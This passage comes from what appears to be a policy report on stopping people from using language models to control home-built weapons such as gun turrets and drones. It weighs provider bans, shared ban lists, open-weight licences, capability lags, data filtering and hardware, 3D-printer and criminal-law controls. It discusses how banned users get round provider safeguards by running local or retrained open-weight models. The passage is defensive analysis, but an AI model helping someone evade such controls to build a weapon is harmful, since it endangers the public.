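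i2Coalition (2024), a hosting industry trade association, objected that the rule had no coherent scope and ignored how little some companies can learn about the people using their services. It wanted the department to promote the industry's own programmes against abuse first. The consultation closed in April 2024, and no final rule seems to have followed. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still lists the rule's status as "processing consultation".

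Since then, Washington has concentrated on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips they are not allowed to buy:

- The House of Representatives passed a bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 that would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' remote access to such chips (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026)). At the end of July it was still waiting for a vote in the Senate, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).
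- A second bill, introduced in June, would let hosts voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, as *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes.
- A Commerce Department rule has been in force since 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

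None of these measures is aimed at a private person renting one machine. The 2024 proposal might affect an American hobbyist indirectly, if hosts checked every customer's identity to find out who was foreign. Those checks could help a host recognise a customer it had already banned, but, as with Anthropic's identity checks, they would not show whether a customer was using a model to control a turret.

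### What model providers can borrow

The table compares the four kinds of company. The column on cloud hosts covers those that rent out computers, since a host that sells access to a model works much like a model provider.

| | App stores | Payment networks | Cloud hosts | Model APIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company sees | The app and its updates | The seller, its line of business and each payment | The account, traffic and complaints, but rarely the content | Requests and replies, with limits under zero data retention |
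| When it checks | Before release and afterwards | When a bank takes on the seller, at each payment and after complaints | Mostly after a complaint or other warning | During use and afterwards |
| How it identifies customers | Developer enrolment and verification | The seller's bank assesses the seller | Account and contact details | Account details, plus photo ID for some Anthropic users |
| Whether companies share sanctions | No known common list | Yes, through Mastercard's MATCH list | They forward some complaints, with no known common list | Occasional tips |
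| How easily the offender replaces the service | Easily for private use, less easily for reaching the public | With difficulty; a new bank takes days or weeks | Often within days | Depends on skill and on the models available elsewhere |
| Appeal | Yes, though it rarely succeeds at Apple | Depends on the bank or processor | The customer can dispute a complaint, often before any suspension | Yes, usually after the ban |

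Of the three kinds of company, only payment networks have an established shared list of offenders. A similar list for model providers would make it harder for someone banned over a weapon to switch to a competitor or buy the same model through a cloud host. But it would also spread wrongful bans from one company to others. In the invented example in the section on detection, a search of all accounts led to more than eleven wrongful bans for each weapon builder caught. A search limited to accounts that seemed to control motors led to hardly any, so its results would be a much better basis for a shared list.

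Banks take MATCH seriously because the card networks can punish them. No company has that power over model providers, so a shared list would have to be voluntary. It would mostly stop people who depend on hosted models. Such a list seems worth trying for confirmed gun projects, provided that people learn they are on it and can appeal to someone other than the company that listed them.

Model providers could adopt cloud hosts' practice of disabling only the part at fault and asking the customer about it. In doubtful cases such as the paintball turret, the provider could block function calling for that project while it waits for an explanation, and leave the customer's other work alone. AWS can send the complaint first because many of its customers are unaware of the abuse and want to stop it. Someone deliberately building a weapon would use the warning to finish the code, so the model provider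 should block the project before asking. If the conversations show a gun and an intended victim, it should instead close the account and consider a police referral.

Hosts also make it easy for strangers to report abuse and tell them what evidence to send. A provider could do the same for weapons by asking for a link to the video, the date and the exact words spoken to the model, then searching its records for those words. This might have identified the engineer with the sentry rifle within hours of his first clip. Such reports would identify almost nobody who builds in private, because a neighbour who sees a strange machine in a garage can't tell whether a language model controls it, or which company's model it is.

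Providers could use the registration scheme suggested earlier to check uses in advance, as app stores check apps. But a store can test the app itself, while a provider would have only the customer's description of the machine.

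## Whether open-weight models make a provider's rules pointless

Registration, shared ban lists and better classifiers affect only people who use a hosted model. If an open-weight model on a home computer can do everything a weapon builder needs, nearly everyone a provider shuts out can use that model instead. In the formula for prevented attempts, *s* is then close to one, so better detection prevents few additional attempts.

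How close *s* has come to one depends on what the model is used for. A model needs little ability to turn a spoken order into a command, but much more to write and debug a machine's software.

### A download cannot be recalled

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot change or delete other people's copies. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch. The model also works without an internet connection, so the developer doesn't see what people ask it to do. Anyone with a copy can retrain it to refuse less, and many open-weight models refuse less to begin with, as Nakao and Takemoto found with their simulated care robot.

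Copies of an open-weight model can spread quickly. Alibaba introduced Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December 2026. By the next day, people could download it in four file formats and run it in several popular programs, according to the Japanese news item *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (oaoage, 2026). AWS, Google Cloud and Dell were also offering it. If Alibaba now discovered a serious problem, it could warn people but could not recall the copies they had already downloaded.

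### What the licences forbid

Some developers forbid weapons uses as a condition of downloading their models. Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3, for example, bars uses that risk death or injury, among them "guns and illegal weapons (including weapon development)" and the operation of heavy machinery. Using a model to control a home-built gun mount therefore breaks Meta's terms as well as Anthropic's. Meta can end the licence of anyone who violates it, and that person must then delete the model. This rule is as strict as an account ban, but it works only if the person complies.

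The Chinese company DeepSeek first released its V3 model in December 2024, under a licence that bans military and illegal use but does not mention private weapons. Using the model to control a turret would probably comply if the turret is legal where its owner lives. Apache 2.0, the licence for Qwen4-35B-A3B, has no restrictions on use. Its conditions concern matters such as keeping copyright notices.

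Permissive licences are now common among the strongest downloadable models. The research group Epoch AI marks DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted. It marks a few others as restricted, but the restrictions are not necessarily about weapons. The licence for Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, requires very large commercial users to display the model's name.

Many developers also have a reason to leave weapons clauses out of their licences, because they want to call them open source. The widely used definition of open source, which Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reprints, forbids discrimination against "fields of endeavor", so a licence that bans weapons work doesn't meet it.

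No developer seems to have taken a private user to court over a weapons clause. In the best-known breach, reported by Reuters in November 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese military adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta replied that it had not authorised the use, but it had no account to close because people can download Llama and run it themselves. To sue a hobbyist who built a gun turret, a developer would have to learn that the turret exists and prove which model it runs, and the hobbyist may have little money. A lawsuit makes more sense against a firm that sells gun-aiming kits, since a firm is easier to find and has revenue.

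### Interpreting commands at home

Qwen4-35B-A3B supports function calling. It has about 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3.8 billion of them for each piece of text, so it runs faster than its size suggests. *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that the model needs 18 gigabytes of memory, which a good home computer has.

The same article reports that the model scores 25 on the Intelligence Index, a set of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. No model under 150 billion parameters scores higher, and GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's hosted models, is only three points ahead.

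Small models could interpret orders for a device better than their scores on the index suggest. Coding, science, knowledge work and general questions each count for a quarter of the index, and all are much harder than turning "look left" into an angle. Llama 3 8B, which is more than two years old, can translate industrial instructions into robot commands. A more relevant test is AutomationBench-AA, in which a model automates tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026), two models small enough for a laptop scored 53% and 48% on it in November.

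Hobbyists often prefer a cheap single-board computer such as a Raspberry Pi, which has less memory and is much slower, so the models that suit it are weaker. Artificial Analysis reported in December that MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, which uses fewer than three billion parameters at a time, scores 11 on the index. Such a model can probably still handle a short list of fixed commands, but it is less certain how well it would handle a vague order or how long it would take to answer on such a small machine.

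Qwen4-35B-A3B accepts text, images and video but not sound, so it could not replace a voice interface by itself. But people have been able to download speech recognition models for years. OpenAI published the weights of one, Whisper, in 2022, and its smallest versions run on very modest hardware.

A builder who loses access to a hosted voice model therefore loses some convenience, and probably some reliability in interpreting casual speech. Gizmodo remarked that open-source models could handle the sentry rifle's spoken commands, which was plausible in January 2025 and is much more likely to be true now. Someone who can already program a motorised mount could probably replace the hosted model within days.

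### Recognising a target

Two engineers showed in March 2024 that target recognition depends little on language models. Luis Wenus and Robert Lukoszko configured a small, commercially available drone to find people and fly towards them, as Live Science's *AI drone that could hunt and kill people built in just hours* recounts. They used an object-detection model and added face recognition. Wenus, who had begun the project as a game, wrote that it "literally took just a few hours to build". No language model provider could have stopped the drone by closing an account, because it did not use a hosted language model to find people.

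The drone was unarmed, and a video of a successful chase doesn't show how often the system lost its target or followed the wrong person. But the basic ability is common. Consumers can buy camera drones that follow a face. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone without a signal.

A language model could help interpret the whole scene, for example by picking out a person from a description. Hosted models used to have a clear advantage at this, but the gap is smaller now that a home computer can run a model that accepts images and video. A general model may still be too slow to follow a moving object.

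The provider had more influence over the programming than over the recognition. Wenus pointed out that building such a system takes technical knowledge, and that AI coding assistants would make the software easier to write. He described himself as an "open source absolutist" but refused to publish the code for this project. Anyone who wanted to copy the system would have to write the software themselves or get help, which a hosted model could refuse to give.

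### Models that move a robot directly

Open vision-language-action models combine recognition and control in one download. OpenVLA was trained on about a million demonstrations that 21 institutions contributed from 22 kinds of robot. Octo, another open model, was trained on a similar variety of robots.

These models have limits that could hinder someone trying to misuse them to control a machine. Most learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, largely of robot arms handling objects, so the owner of an unusual machine would probably have to record new ones. Li and colleagues point out that models that generate a movement piece by piece take longer as the number of joints grows, which is a problem for machines that have to react fast. Newer designs improve speed and smoothness by producing the whole movement at once or planning several movements ahead.

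Mistakes also accumulate over a long task. If a robot has a 99% chance of getting each step right and one wrong step ruins the job, it completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). This is only a rough guide, because real robots can sometimes recover from a mistake, and one mistake often makes the next more likely.

A gun mount that turns and tilts doesn't need a vision-language-action model, because simpler tracking software is faster and easier to correct. These models are more relevant to someone who wants a robot arm or a humanoid robot to handle a weapon. That is still difficult because of the robot and the training data, neither of which a language model's provider controls.

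### Help with engineering

Open-weight models lag hosted models most at long technical work. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap in days, by finding when a publicly available hosted model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

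The lag grows between releases. Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

Other measurements give similar results. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have been four months behind hosted ones on average since January 2026. Mozilla used data from the evaluator METR, which measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. For leading hosted models that length doubles every 5.5 months, and open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind. Hosted models can therefore handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long. When Claude Opus 4.6 could manage twelve hours of work, the best open-weight models could manage about seven. Much of the software for a home-built device divides into jobs shorter than seven hours.

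However, these figures may overstate how capable open-weight models are. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that 60% of it uses private tests or hidden answers, which developers cannot train on. The gap between the best hosted model and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12. Training on public tests may not explain the whole change, because the new tests are also harder, which could by itself spread the scores out. Still, a builder's problem is more like a private test than a public one, because no model developer has seen that particular machine.

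On the new index, the gap is wide between the best models and those that fit in a home:

| Type of model | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leading hosted model | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| Leading open-weight model | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| Open-weight, 552 billion parameters | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 33 |
| Open-weight, about 35 billion parameters | Qwen4-35B-A3B | 25 |
| Open-weight, 27 and 33 billion parameters | Qwen3.8 27B and Nanbeige4.3-33B | 20 |
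| Open-weight, 15 billion parameters | MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | 11 |

Most people can't run the better open-weight models on their own computers because the models need too much memory. Even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model with 35 billion parameters takes up about 17.5 gigabytes, and one with 552 billion takes up about 276. A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes. Someone who wants to use a large open-weight model usually has to rent computers or pay a company that runs the model, and either way they need an account with a company again.

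Epoch AI estimated that models that fit on one consumer graphics card costing under $2,500 lagged 6 to 12 months behind the best models of any kind. But the data end in August 2025, and it warned that the real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests. The change of index supports that warning. Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the older version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, and 20 on the new one. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, but those of hosted models fell much less.

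Small models do especially badly when the work has to meet a professional standard. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a program's maintainer would accept a model's change to it. Nanbeige4.3-33B passed 11% of the time and Qwen3.8 27B passed 15%. These rates understate how often the models could write usable turret software, since a builder may only need it to work once. They still suggest that a novice would get a lot of faulty code and have trouble fixing it.

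The robot experiments give a rough idea of what open-weight models can now do. Claude Fable 5 did best in Anthropic and Andon Labs' tests of software for a drone that follows a person. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro now has a higher overall score than Fable 5 had, so a skilled builder who rents enough computing power can probably get comparable help from it. If the lag of 6 to 12 months still held, a model that runs on a home gaming card would now be at least as good as the one that helped the faster team with its robot dog in Project Fetch in 2025. Both comparisons rely on general test scores, and a model can score well overall and still be poor at working with hardware.

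The lag also varies by subject. In hacking, the best open-weight model is 6 to 7 months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. No comparable measurement exists for controlling machines.

### Why many offenders may stay with a provider

Many people who lose access to a hosted model will not install a local one, though the case against provider rules assumes they will. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, describes running local models in a small software business on a professional graphics card. Ellis had good reason to like the card, which paid for itself within two or three months, but the models still could not work unsupervised. They got stuck in endless loops and invented facts, especially when compressed to fit a consumer card. Newer models may be better, but someone with no programming experience would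 find these failures much harder to deal with than Ellis did.

Cost is a weaker barrier, and it is falling. An average task on the index costs $26.54 with Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. If that continues, work of the same quality will cost about $3 to $5 per task by the end of 2027. Cost has never done much to stop someone who only needs short commands, because those are already cheap.

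Some known offenders stayed on hosted services when they had alternatives. The Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI closed the first. The Russian drone team that Anthropic caught had Claude write the software, even though it planned to put a small local model on each finished drone. The team evidently thought a hosted model was worth the risk for engineering but unnecessary in flight. These cases can't show how often offenders stay, because a provider sees only those who do.

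People often run open-weight models on a company's computers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reported in August that Fireworks, which runs such models for customers, handles more than 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. A company like Fireworks has customer accounts and could screen requests for weapon projects, whatever the model's licence allows. If every such company did so, a banned person would have to set up the model themselves, at home or on a rented computer.

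How much this helps depends on how many excluded people can manage without a provider. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of every 100 people shut out by bans can set up a local model, and 27 of them do. Of the other 70, 14 find a replacement. Then *s* is (27 + 14)/100, or 0.41. If half of all attempts are detected in time and 70% of bans hold, as in the earlier example, the bans prevent 0.5 × 0.7 × (1 − 0.41), or about 21% of attempts.

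Now suppose someone releases a free program that installs a local model and connects it to motors with a few clicks. If 42 of the 70 less skilled people use it, *s* rises to 0.69 and the bans prevent about 11%, even though the models have not improved. Easy-to-use software may therefore weaken provider rules more than the next strong open-weight release.

Rules on hosted models have other benefits that the formula leaves out. A person who starts on a hosted service and switches later leaves a record, which may help the police even if the ban achieved nothing. In the Florida case, the man's messages to ChatGPT were useful because the company could read them. If he had run a model on his own laptop, no provider would have seen the messages and been able to report him.

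The lag also gives the public some time. If a new hosted model makes a dangerous project much easier, open-weight models will probably take a few months to catch up, and models that run on a home computer will probably take longer. Providers can use that time to see who tries the project and to warn others. The lag doesn't help with abilities that open-weight models already have, such as interpreting commands.

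### What developers and download sites can do

A developer can remove dangerous subjects from the training data before training a model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering texts about dangerous biology out of the data for small language models. Up to 10,000 steps of further training on the subject largely failed to teach it to the models, and the filtering did not worsen their performance on unrelated tasks. However, the models could still use dangerous information that a user gave them.

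Filtering suits biology because the dangerous knowledge is specialised and most people never need it. But aiming a camera takes geometry, motor control and ordinary programming, and a model without those skills would be useless for robotics and much else. Filtering out texts about guns and ballistics might make a model worse at helping with the weapon itself, but the model could still point a motorised mount at a moving object.

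Testing before release is more promising for engineering help. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model still fell short of o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already judged below its threshold for high risk. This kind of retraining is the right test for open weights because it measures how dangerous a malicious owner could make the model after removing its refusals.

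A developer could test for weapons work in the same way, for example by having the retrained model write software for a drone that follows a person. Deciding what to do with the result is harder. A model that can write this software would also be useful to rescue teams and film crews, and holding it back prevents very little if other downloadable models can already do the same. The test is most valuable when a model is about to exceed everything available for download, because the developer can then keep it hosted for longer and see how people misuse it before releasing the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro already had a score on the new index in October, at least eight days before its weights came out, but Moonshot would have learned more from a few months of hosting.

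Download sites can remove files, but copies tend to reappear elsewhere. 404 Media reported in July 2025 that after Civitai banned models that imitate real people, users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a much larger model-sharing site. Removing a popular general-purpose model would achieve even less, because thousands of people would already have it.

Removal should work better for a narrow model that someone has trained to aim a weapon. Its purpose is obvious and it has few legitimate users, and a site that deletes it within hours might leave few copies. Sites could also ban the account that posted it and warn other sites. Skilled builders would still make their own version, but people who can only follow instructions would lose access to a ready-made one.

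Governments could forbid the release of the weights of powerful models. The US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. An American ban would have done little about this problem, because it would not have affected existing copies and the best open-weight models are Chinese. It would also have taken useful tools from many people who have nothing to do with weapons.

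### A verdict for each role

Provider rules do little to stop anyone who can program from using a language model to interpret weapon commands, because downloaded models are already good enough for this and will get better. The rules still stop people who cannot install a replacement, and a ban during an attack would disable a device that relies on the provider's API. Providers should keep refusing such commands, since doing so takes little effort, but they should expect most of the benefit to come from the evidence they collect.

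Providers never controlled target recognition. In 2024 a hobbyist could do it without a hosted language model, so a ban from every provider would not have stopped the hobbyist's drone. Providers still have good reason to look at the pictures customers send, because these may reveal a weapon project that uses a hosted model for something else. Providers don't control the use of vision-language-action models either, though people who use them face harder technical problems.

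The rules matter most for engineering help. A novice gains far more from a leading hosted model than from any model that runs on a gaming graphics card, and may not be able to finish the project without the hosted model. But the provider has to refuse or block the work before the model writes the code, and the protection is temporary. If the 2025 estimate of a 6 to 12 month lag still holds, then by about the end of 2027 a home computer will be able to give the help that Claude Fable 5.2 gives today. Results on private tests suggest it will take longer.

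## Controls on hardware, design files and conduct

Someone who runs a language model at home still needs a machine for it to control, and still has to obey the law. Hardware makers, printer rules and criminal law can therefore restrict that person whichever model they use, even if nobody can switch it off. Most of these controls have gaps that leave out a home-built gun mount. The one that covers it most closely, a proposed Massachusetts ban on armed robots, does not seem to have become law.

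### What robot makers promise and sell

In October 2022 six robotics companies pledged in a letter not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. The signatories were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. Fortune (2022) quotes their argument that arming widely available robots that can go where people live and work "raises new risks of harm and serious ethical issues". Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) describes the letter as the product of long discussion among the signatories over the previous year.

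The pledge restrains the companies that signed it, but not their customers. Unitree signed, and it apparently made the robot that shot the YouTube presenter with a BB gun, though it may not have known about the video beforehand. Other firms never signed. The law firm Mintz's analysis, *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), mentions people who sell robots with flamethrowers and mount machine guns on robot dogs.

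Boston Dynamics had already found in 2021 that it could do little about a customer who ignored its wishes. The company MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog, and invited the public to steer it over the internet while it wrecked an art gallery. According to MSCHF, as reported by CBS News, Boston Dynamics hated the idea and offered two more Spots for free if MSCHF removed the gun. Boston Dynamics also publicly condemned the event.

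Boston Dynamics' terms of sale barred customers from using its Spot robot to harm or intimidate people or animals. According to Vice, the penalty the company named for breaking the terms was the loss of the warranty on the $74,500 robot. Vice concluded that the company had no control over a Spot after selling it. Losing the warranty makes repairs more expensive, but it doesn't stop a customer from using the robot with a gun mounted on it.

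Boston Dynamics has more power before a sale. It checks buyers against a US government list of people barred from certain purchases, and its terms (Boston Dynamics, 2020) allowed it to cancel an order if the intended use would break the law. One of its executives told Digital Trends that the company often turns down sales that fall outside its terms, including a lucrative one to a haunted house that wanted robots to scare visitors. But the haunted house had been honest about its plans, whereas a buyer who means to attach a gun can say the robot is for research, and someone who buys one second-hand doesn't have to tell the company anything.

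The engineer with the sentry rifle built the machine himself, so he did not need a robot maker. A shop that sells motors knows even less than Boston Dynamics about what customers will do with its products.

### The flight limits DJI removed

The Chinese drone maker DJI used to keep its drones out of restricted areas by technical means, whatever their owners intended. The drones compared their GPS position with a map of these areas and would not enter them, a method called geofencing (Fortune, 2015). DJI introduced a mandatory update for its main models in December 2015, a few months after a drone crashed into the stands at the US Open tennis tournament.

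On 13 January 2025, DJI turned its restricted zones in the United States into "enhanced warning zones", after making a similar change in the European Union the year before. DJI's app still warns pilots near airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires but no longer stops them from flying there, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*.

DJI (2025) presents the change as consistent with the aims of Remote ID, the US system under which drones broadcast their identity and position. Remote ID can help the authorities find a pilot who has already broken the rules, whereas geofencing prevented the flight. A warning is enough for a pilot who didn't know about the airport, but it won't stop a malicious one.

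DJI's old geofencing limits checked where a drone was, but not what it carried or whom it followed, so an armed drone could have flown freely over an ordinary street. They also covered only drones that came with DJI's software. Still, DJI's system shows that a manufacturer can build in a restriction that does not rely on the customer's promise, and can later remove it from drones already sold.

### Printers that refuse to make gun parts

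New York and California now want 3D printers to work somewhat like DJI's drones once did. These printers build objects layer by layer from a digital design, and people can use them to make guns or gun parts without serial numbers.

New York's law, signed on 27 May 2026, requires a technical control and creates new crimes. A panel of experts will set standards for software that compares each design with a library of gun parts and refuses to print close matches. Lieb (2026) reports in *First-of-its-kind law in New York* that the requirement will start in 2029 at the earliest, and later if the panel finds that the technology isn't ready. Barros Farrar writes in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that the state has also made it a felony to sell or distribute gun-printing code without a gunsmith's licence and a federal firearms licence.

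California's law is weaker than the bill its legislators first considered. The June version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), would have banned the sale of any printer model not on a state list. An earlier version would also have made it a crime to disable the blocking software in order to make guns. The version that became law on 26 September, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), relies on ASTM International, a private standards body with no duty to act, to publish a standard for blocking technology. From July 2027 at the latest, the state must check every quarter whether ASTM has done so. If it has, the state has two years to issue its own guidance, which could arrive as late as mid-2031. If there is no standard by July 2029, the state can stop checking.

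No printer has to carry the software yet, so there is no measure of its effect. According to Justice Department figures that Lieb cites, federal authorities received reports of about 1,600 privately made guns recovered from crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. The department did not say how many of them were printed.

Opinions differ on whether blocking can work. An employee of Physna, which sells software for comparing shapes, told Lieb that the method is mature and ready for this use. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, supports both states' legislation but predicts that "it's not going to work", because criminals will change their designs or print elsewhere. Rory Mir of the digital rights group EFF expects the software to block harmless pipes and wall hooks. The best argument for blocking is Barros Farrar's, that a little inconvenience may put off most people even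 if it can't stop the determined ones.

False alarms could be a serious problem because gun parts, like the weapon projects a provider searches for, are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in New York print 10 million objects a year, of which 1,000 are gun parts. Software that recognises 90% of the gun parts and wrongly refuses 0.1% of everything else would block 900 gun parts and about 10,000 other objects. A model provider can ask a reviewer to look at doubtful cases, but a home printer has no reviewer, and sending designs to a company for checking would expose private work.

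Laws against sharing gun designs apply before anyone starts printing. California already allows civil lawsuits against people who knowingly distribute gun-printing code, which gives file-sharing websites a reason to remove the files when someone reports them. As with AI models, removal doesn't delete the copies people already have, but it can still hinder beginners, who tend to look on popular sites first.

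For a gun turret, these controls matter only if the builder has no gun, and the sentry rifle's builder already had one. The bracket that holds a gun on a motorised mount is not a gun part and may look much like a camera bracket, so the software would probably allow it to be printed. Printer rules are more relevant to people who can't legally buy a gun, such as teenagers and convicted felons, whatever they plan to do with it.

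### Armed drones and remotely fired guns

In the US, Section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, reproduced by midwestpa24 on a pilots' forum, forbids anyone to operate an unmanned aircraft "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" without authorisation from the head of the Federal Aviation Administration. Doing so is an offence even if the drone never fires. But the section does not cover an armed drone that is never flown, or any ground-based machine.

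The European Union's drone regulation of 2019 has a broader rule for hobbyists. In its "open" category, which covers most flights that need no prior authorisation, a drone may not carry dangerous goods, such as explosives, or drop any material. The ban on dropping things is easy to apply because nobody has to decide whether the object is a weapon. Like the American ban, the rule does not cover turrets.

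A gun on a fixed mount falls mainly under ordinary firearm law, which in the United States mostly regulates who may have a gun and what kind, rather than how the owner fires it. One exception is the federal definition of a machine gun, which covers a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". Private individuals generally may not own a machine gun made after 1986. In *United States v. Camp* (2003), a federal appeals court held that a rifle met this definition because a single press on an added switch kept it firing. A turret that fires a burst on one spoken order might therefore be an illegal machine gun. But the Supreme Court read the definition narrowly in a 2024 case about another rifle accessory, and no court seems to have decided whether a spoken order counts as a function of the trigger.

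A New York law in force since 25 August 2026 punishes people for misusing drones. *N.Y. Penal Law Section 280.05* (Public.Law, 2026) makes it a misdemeanour to fly a drone "in a nefarious manner" or over prohibited places without approval. The New York State Assembly (2026) lists using a drone to commit a crime, to harass or unlawfully watch people, and to interfere with the emergency services. Most of this was already illegal, so the law mainly gives prosecutors an extra charge.

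### The Massachusetts ban

Massachusetts came closest to banning the sentry rifle itself. The Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) would prohibit knowingly making, modifying, selling, possessing or operating a robotic device with a weapon mounted on it. The bill defines a robotic device as one that can move or fly and operates at a distance from its operator, on commands or in response to sensors. A weapon is any device designed to threaten, injure, incapacitate or kill a person.

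These definitions leave fewer cases unclear than OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies do. A motorised rifle that aims on command would almost certainly fall under them, though a defence lawyer might argue that a turret bolted to the floor is not capable of "movement" in the intended sense. A paintball turret is still a doubtful case, because paintball guns are designed for a game in which people shoot each other.

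A first offender would serve at least 18 months in prison, with no suspended sentence, and could get five years. That would apply even to a hobbyist who owns his rifle legally and fires only at balloons. He could ask the attorney general for a waiver if the machine was solely for education or entertainment. A company like the one the sentry rifle's builder later founded would need either a waiver or a federal defence contract. Anyone harmed by a violation could also sue. A long mandatory sentence seems excessive for a first offence that endangered nobody. If judges could choose a fine or probation, they could treat the balloon shooter and a would-be killer differently.

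The House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026. In July the Senate added a similar ban to a large economic development bill, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Economic Development Bill* (2026). PRIA's *An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth* (2026) records that this larger bill went to a committee of both chambers to reconcile their versions. There is no sign that the ban has been enacted since. Boston Dynamics supported the proposal at a hearing in 2025, which suggests it does not consider its own terms of sale sufficient.

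Both chambers of California's legislature unanimously approved a bill to ban armed robots in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because it would have restricted police use too much. The Massachusetts bill is meant to avoid that objection by letting police use armed robots against explosives and, when someone's life is in imminent danger, to destroy property.

### What prosecutors can already do

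Supporters of the Massachusetts bill pointed to two criminal cases. The Franklin Observer's *Mass. House approves `weaponized' drone bill* reports that authorities caught a man in Tennessee in November 2024 as he prepared to attack an energy substation with a drone bomb. In May 2026 an Arizona teenager was sent to prison for planning to set off an explosive attached to a drone at a pride parade in Phoenix. As the newspaper describes them, neither case involved a language model.

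The two cases are a better argument for good investigation than for a new law, since existing law was enough to arrest one man and imprison the other before anyone was hurt. A ban on armed robots would also let police act when they find the machine but can't prove a plan to use it. The engineer with the sentry rifle, for example, threatened nobody and does not seem to have faced any charge.

Applied to his project, the controls would have had these effects:

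| Control | When it acts | Effect on the sentry rifle |
|---|---|---|
| Robot makers' pledge and terms | Before a sale; after a breach, only the warranty is lost | None, because he built the machine himself |
| DJI's former flight limits | During flight, before harm | None |
| Printer blocking | Before harm, from 2029 at the earliest | Probably none, because he had a rifle |
| Federal ban on armed drones | Once the drone flies | None |
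| Federal machine-gun law | On possession, before harm | Possible prosecution, if one order counts as one function of the trigger |
| Massachusetts bill, if enacted | On possession, before harm | Probable prosecution in that state, unless he had a waiver |

A ban on possession still depends on somebody finding the machine, and no provider can help with that if the builder uses a local model. But a neighbour who sees a rifle on a motorised mount could call the police, and neither would need to know whether a language model controls it. The ban would also help when the builder uses a hosted model. If reviewers find a gun turret in a customer's conversations but no threat to anyone, they can currently do little more than close the account. If the turret were illegal, the police could act on a report, though OpenAI would first have to extend its referrals beyond imminent threats.
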